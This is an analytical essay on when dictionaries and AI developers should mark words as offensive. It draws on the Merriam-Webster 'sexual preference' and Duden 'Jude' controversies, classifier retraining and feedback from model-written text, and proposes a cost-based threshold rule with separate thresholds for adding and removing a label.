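At a Senate hearing on 13 October 2020, the Supreme Court nominee Amy Coney Barrett said that she had never discriminated "on the basis of sexual preference". Senator Mazie Hirono called the phrase "offensive and outdated", because opponents of gay rights use it to suggest that people choose their orientation. Barrett apologised for any offence. By the next day, Merriam-Webster had labelled that sense of "preference" offensive. Snopes, a fact-checking site, confirmed from archived pages that the entry did not have the label on 28 September.

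Critics suspected that the editors had changed the dictionary to help one side. TheBlaze, a conservative outlet, pointed out that the new note called the term "widely considered offensive", although the editors had given no such warning before the hearing. The Federalist (2020) listed Democrats who had recently used the phrase without objection, including Joe Biden and two members of the committee. Those examples show that the speakers meant no insult, and perhaps that the norm was less widely known than the note implied, but not how gay and bisexual people heard the phrase. The Human Rights Campaign, which represents many of them, told Snopes that "preference" implies a choice and that people had used this assumption to weaken legal protections.

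Peter Sokolowski of Merriam-Webster said that the company updates entries several times a year and sometimes releases a change early when many people look a word up. He said such a revision "differs only in celerity" and still reflects evidence of use. This is plausible, because a dictionary is most useful when readers are asking about a word. But readers couldn't check his account, because they couldn't see when the editors had made the decision or what evidence they had used. Anyone who checked the dictionary on 14 October to judge the senator's claim would also have found a label that seemed to confirm it, even though the hearing had helped prompt the label's release.

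A developer who updates a model during a political argument will face the same suspicion. Storing the decision date and the evidence separately from the release date would partly address this. When the evidence is weak, the developer can leave the label unchanged until the argument is over and tell users who ask that the term is in dispute.

### A warning that the people named did not want

Duden is the leading dictionary of standard German. In early 2022 its online entry for "Jude" (Jew) had a note that people occasionally perceive the word as discriminatory because of how the Nazis used it, and that in those cases writers usually choose phrases such as "Jewish fellow citizens". Joseph Schuster, head of the Central Council of Jews in Germany, replied that the word was neither an insult nor discriminatory. The council's director, Daniel Botmann, wrote on Twitter, "Is it okay to say Jew? Yes!",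 and asked people not to use the phrases Duden listed (The Independent's *German dictionary changes definition of 'Jew' after outcry* (2022)).

The publisher rewrote the note about a week after the objections. It now says that people have debated the words for decades because of their antisemitic use, that the words are still in wide and ordinary use, and that the Central Council favours them.

The main available source for Duden's explanation is *Steer clear of the word 'Jew', dictionary says*, a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT that quotes German media. A spokeswoman said that politicians in particular look for alternatives because of the word's negative connotations. Kathrin Kunkel-Razum, then the chief editor, said she could understand the criticism and that the note had existed for years, but an Associated Press report in the Independent calls it a recent addition. If Kunkel-Razum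 was right, the editors' mistake was leaving a bad note unreviewed rather than adding it too quickly.

The note may well have been accurate about politicians, who do hesitate over the word. But the editors put the discomfort of mostly non-Jewish speakers where readers expect to learn what Jews find insulting. Schuster acknowledged that the editors meant well and that some people do use the word as an insult in schoolyards, but he wanted to avoid "solidifying" that use, which a label can itself do. Duden's deputy head, Neuhaus (2023), later used "Jude" as an example in a talk, *Semantische Kämpfe und Warndreiecke im Wörterbuch* (roughly, "Semantic battles and warning triangles in the dictionary"), and asked how far the label "discriminatory" sets a norm.

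A model that followed the old note would have replaced an ordinary name with phrases that the Central Council considers distancing. The case also shows that fast updating can be right. Duden's editors withdrew the warning within days after the main organisation of the people concerned publicly objected and explained why.

### Political pressure and other countries' norms

Lexicographers have long been accused of taking sides. The Los Angeles Times article *How does the dictionary define racism?* reports that in 1866 an American newspaper accused "radicals" of putting partisan definitions into new editions of Webster's dictionary. It also describes how, in 2020, Kennedy Mitchum asked Merriam-Webster to mention systemic racism in its definition of "racism", because people were quoting the existing definition to deny that systemic racism existed. She had an answer within a day, and the editors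 agreed to revise the entry. They promised to follow real-world usage and not to promote a viewpoint. A request like hers is a legitimate reason to review an entry, but the revision still has to rest on evidence that people use the word that way.

Some governments have banned new usages. Arkansas's governor banned "Latinx" from state documents in 2023. In *Der neue Rechtschreibduden 2024 und die Öffentlichkeit* ("The new Duden spelling dictionary of 2024 and the public"), Kunkel-Razum (2026) reports that Saxony, Bavaria and Hesse have banned asterisks and similar gender-inclusive signs inside words in schools. She doubts the formal basis for the bans and doubts that banning language is a suitable tool in a democracy. A model drafting a document for one of these authorities should follow its rules, but developers shouldn't treat those rules as evidence that the banned forms offend anyone,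 or apply them elsewhere.

A norm can also spread to places where it doesn't fit. Some critics call "Latinx" an imposition by English speakers on Spanish, whose main academy rejects the neutral "x" and has kept the word out of its dictionary. A model that used "Latinx" in Spanish text would be taking a side in that dispute. The "OK" sign is a symbol of inner perfection in yoga and forms part of several words in American Sign Language, so a classifier trained on American news could flag an Indian yoga teacher for using it. But the sign's hateful associations have also spread to other countries, so country alone can't determine what it means. ADL notes that the person who bombed a school in Jakarta in November 2025 had first posted a photo of themselves making the sign.

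Even a careful local decision may affect too many people. When Oxford Languages stopped displaying the Portuguese definition of "mulher-solteira", it also disappeared from Google Search, so readers in regions where the definition was accurate lost correct information.

### Changes that users cannot see

Critics of Merriam-Webster could prove that the entry had changed because an archive had kept the old page, but users of a hosted model or classifier usually can't do this. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon et al., 2023) studied the effects of such changes in Google's Perspective, a toxicity classifier that the company regularly retrained to correct weaknesses and biases. Rescoring the same texts with a newer version changed the ranking of language models in a widely used set of benchmarks. Comparisons between old published scores and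 new ones could therefore be wrong.

Suppose a forum hides comments that score above 0.8, and retraining the model moves a comment containing a reclaimed word from 0.82 to 0.78. The comment becomes visible, which may be an improvement, but nobody at the forum decided to show it. If another comment moves the other way, the staff won't be able to tell its author why it was hidden.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues could give a training cutoff for GPT-4o but not for Perspective or OpenAI's moderation software, so they couldn't say how current the vocabulary of either system was meant to be. Google has since announced that it will end Perspective after 2026. After that, researchers won't be able to score new texts and old ones with the same version, and results that depended on Perspective will be hard to check.

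Developers still need to retrain models to correct outdated norms, but they can reduce the risks by numbering each version, keeping the old version available for a while, and publishing a list of the words whose treatment has changed. If they keep word records, they could produce this list automatically by comparing the records from two dates.

### When models supply the evidence

A model's fixed preference for a name such as "Roma" can distort later evidence of usage considerably. Suppose people use a new name 40 percent of the time and an older name otherwise. A model always uses the new name, and models write 30 percent of the text in a collection. The observed share of the new name is:

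(share written by people × people's rate) + (share written by models × models' rate) = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.58

An editor would see a majority for the new name even though most people still preferred the old one. If the next model learned from the same collection, it would have even stronger evidence for always using the new name. People may also copy the model's wording, in which case the early update would actually change usage.

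Developers can reverse the calculation only if they know how much of the text came from models. With an observed share of 58 percent, people's own rate would be about 48 percent if models wrote a fifth of the text, and only 30 percent if they wrote two-fifths. Recorded speech, surveys and text from before chatbots are safer evidence, but the older text can't show recent change.

Avoiding a word also distorts the evidence about how people use it. Suppose a word appears in 100 harmless passages and 25 hostile ones in a year, so 20 percent of its uses are hostile. If models then write half of the harmless passages and substitute another word, 50 harmless uses remain and the hostile share rises to 33 percent, though people are no more hostile than before. The developer would then see evidence for caution that the models had created. Nunberg's theory of slurs suggests how the word could also come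 to signal hostility. If polite writers abandon it because software steers them away, mainly hostile speakers will still use it, and a label that was premature could become accurate.

### A rule for changing a label

A developer can't wait for certainty, so the practical question is how strong the evidence has to be. Let *p* be the probability that a word is now offensive, by whatever definition the developer has adopted. Labelling a harmless word makes the model avoid it needlessly, at a cost C1. Leaving an offensive word unlabelled lets the model insult people, at a cost C2. The expected costs are:

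- if the developer adds the label: (1 − *p*) × C1
- if the developer does not: *p* × C2

The label is the cheaper choice when *p* × C2 is greater than (1 − *p*) × C1, which rearranges to:

*p* > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

If giving offence is four times as bad as needlessly avoiding a word, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. The developer should then label a word offensive whenever the chance that it has become so exceeds one in five, even if it is probably still harmless.

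The risks depend on what the model is doing, so the same word can call for different decisions in different tasks. The figures here are only illustrative.

| Task | C1 | C2 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model's own words, with an accepted alternative available | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Choosing the model's own words, with only awkward alternatives | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Warning users about a word in their own draft | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
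| Refusing to define or translate a word | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |

A model could have switched from "sexual preference" to "sexual orientation" in its own writing well before it had grounds to correct anybody else's wording, because "sexual orientation" is familiar and offends few people. By contrast, avoiding "Jude" had a serious drawback, because the proposed alternatives annoyed the people they were meant to protect.

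The estimate of *p* has to allow for evidence that isn't independent. Suppose a developer starts with *p* at 5 percent, and each report of offence is three times as likely to arrive if the word is offensive as if it is not. One report raises *p* to about 14 percent, which is below the 0.2 threshold. Three independent reports raise it to about 59 percent. If all three came from one campaign, like the one about the "OK" sign, they count as one report, so *p* stays at about 14 percent and the developer should not apply the label yet.

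Estimates also vary from one review to the next because each uses a different sample. With a single threshold, a label would keep appearing and disappearing when *p* is close to it. Using separate thresholds prevents most of this. The developer adds a label when *p* rises above 0.3, removes it when *p* falls below 0.1, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

| Review | Estimate of *p* | One threshold (0.2) | Two thresholds (0.3 and 0.1) |
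|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | No label | No label |
| 2 | 0.23 | Label | No label |
| 3 | 0.17 | No label | No label |
| 4 | 0.24 | Label | No label |
| 5 | 0.31 | Label | Label |
| 6 | 0.19 | No label | Label |
| 7 | 0.22 | Label | Label |
| 8 | 0.09 | No label | No label |

A single threshold changes the label six times in eight reviews, while two thresholds change it twice. The extra changes bring no benefit, because labelling and not labelling have the same expected loss, 0.8, when *p* is exactly 0.2. Suppose that *p* stays at 0.2 and that monthly estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.04. A single threshold would change the label about six times a year. With two thresholds, an unlabelled word would have about a 7 percent chance of gaining a label by accident in a year.

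The drawback is that labels change later. If *p* rises by 0.02 a month as a word becomes offensive, it takes five months to go from 0.2 to 0.3, and the model keeps using the word in the meantime. If avoiding a harmless word causes a loss of 1 a month and using an offensive one causes a loss of 4, the extra expected loss from having no label is 5*p* − 1 a month, which grows from 0 to 0.5 over the delay. This adds up to about 1.25, slightly more than the loss from avoiding a harmless word for five weeks. A word whose *p* falls at the same rate keeps its label five months longer, with the same total loss. If a scandal raises *p* by 0.1 a month, the delay is only one month.

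These calculations are unreliable because nobody can measure the harm of an insult on the same scale as the harm of an awkward sentence, and developers who dislike a result can adjust the numbers. The rule is still useful because it makes developers state their assumptions where others can challenge them. The low removal threshold deserves particular scrutiny, since a developer must be 90 percent sure that a word is harmless before dropping its label, and people who are reclaiming the word may wait a long time. Exempting self-description from the label would spare them most of that wait.

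### The harm of waiting

Keeping an old norm is also a decision, and it mostly harms the people the word insults. Merriam-Webster's Collegiate dictionary had no warning label on "redskin" for 73 years. If the harms are weighted as before, the expected loss from a month without a label is 0.25 higher than from a month with one when *p* is 0.25, and 3.5 higher when *p* is 0.9. Spending three months on a survey is therefore reasonable when the evidence is close to the threshold, but hard to defend when nearly everyone concerned has already objected.

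Waiting also favours large groups over small ones. Pew could survey 5,078 Hispanic adults, but the evidence for "Gypsy" included no survey of Romani people in any country. If a developer requires the same amount of evidence for every word, the smallest groups will wait longest, even though they may be just as sure that a word insults them. Michelle Hasenjaeger, an autistic woman quoted in The Western Front, said that hearing "retarded" sometimes made her feel like "less of a person". Such statements can't show how many people feel the same, but they are a good reason to begin a review without waiting for counts.

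Developers can reduce both kinds of harm by making changes more slowly when they are harder to undo. A new entry in a word record can take effect the same day and be removed just as fast, so a provisional label with a review date a few months away does limited damage if it proves wrong. A label that has already shaped a model's training data, or a blocklist that nobody reopens, may last for years. Developers should therefore keep a provisional label in the records, and out of the next model's training examples, until it has survived at least one review on fresh evidence.
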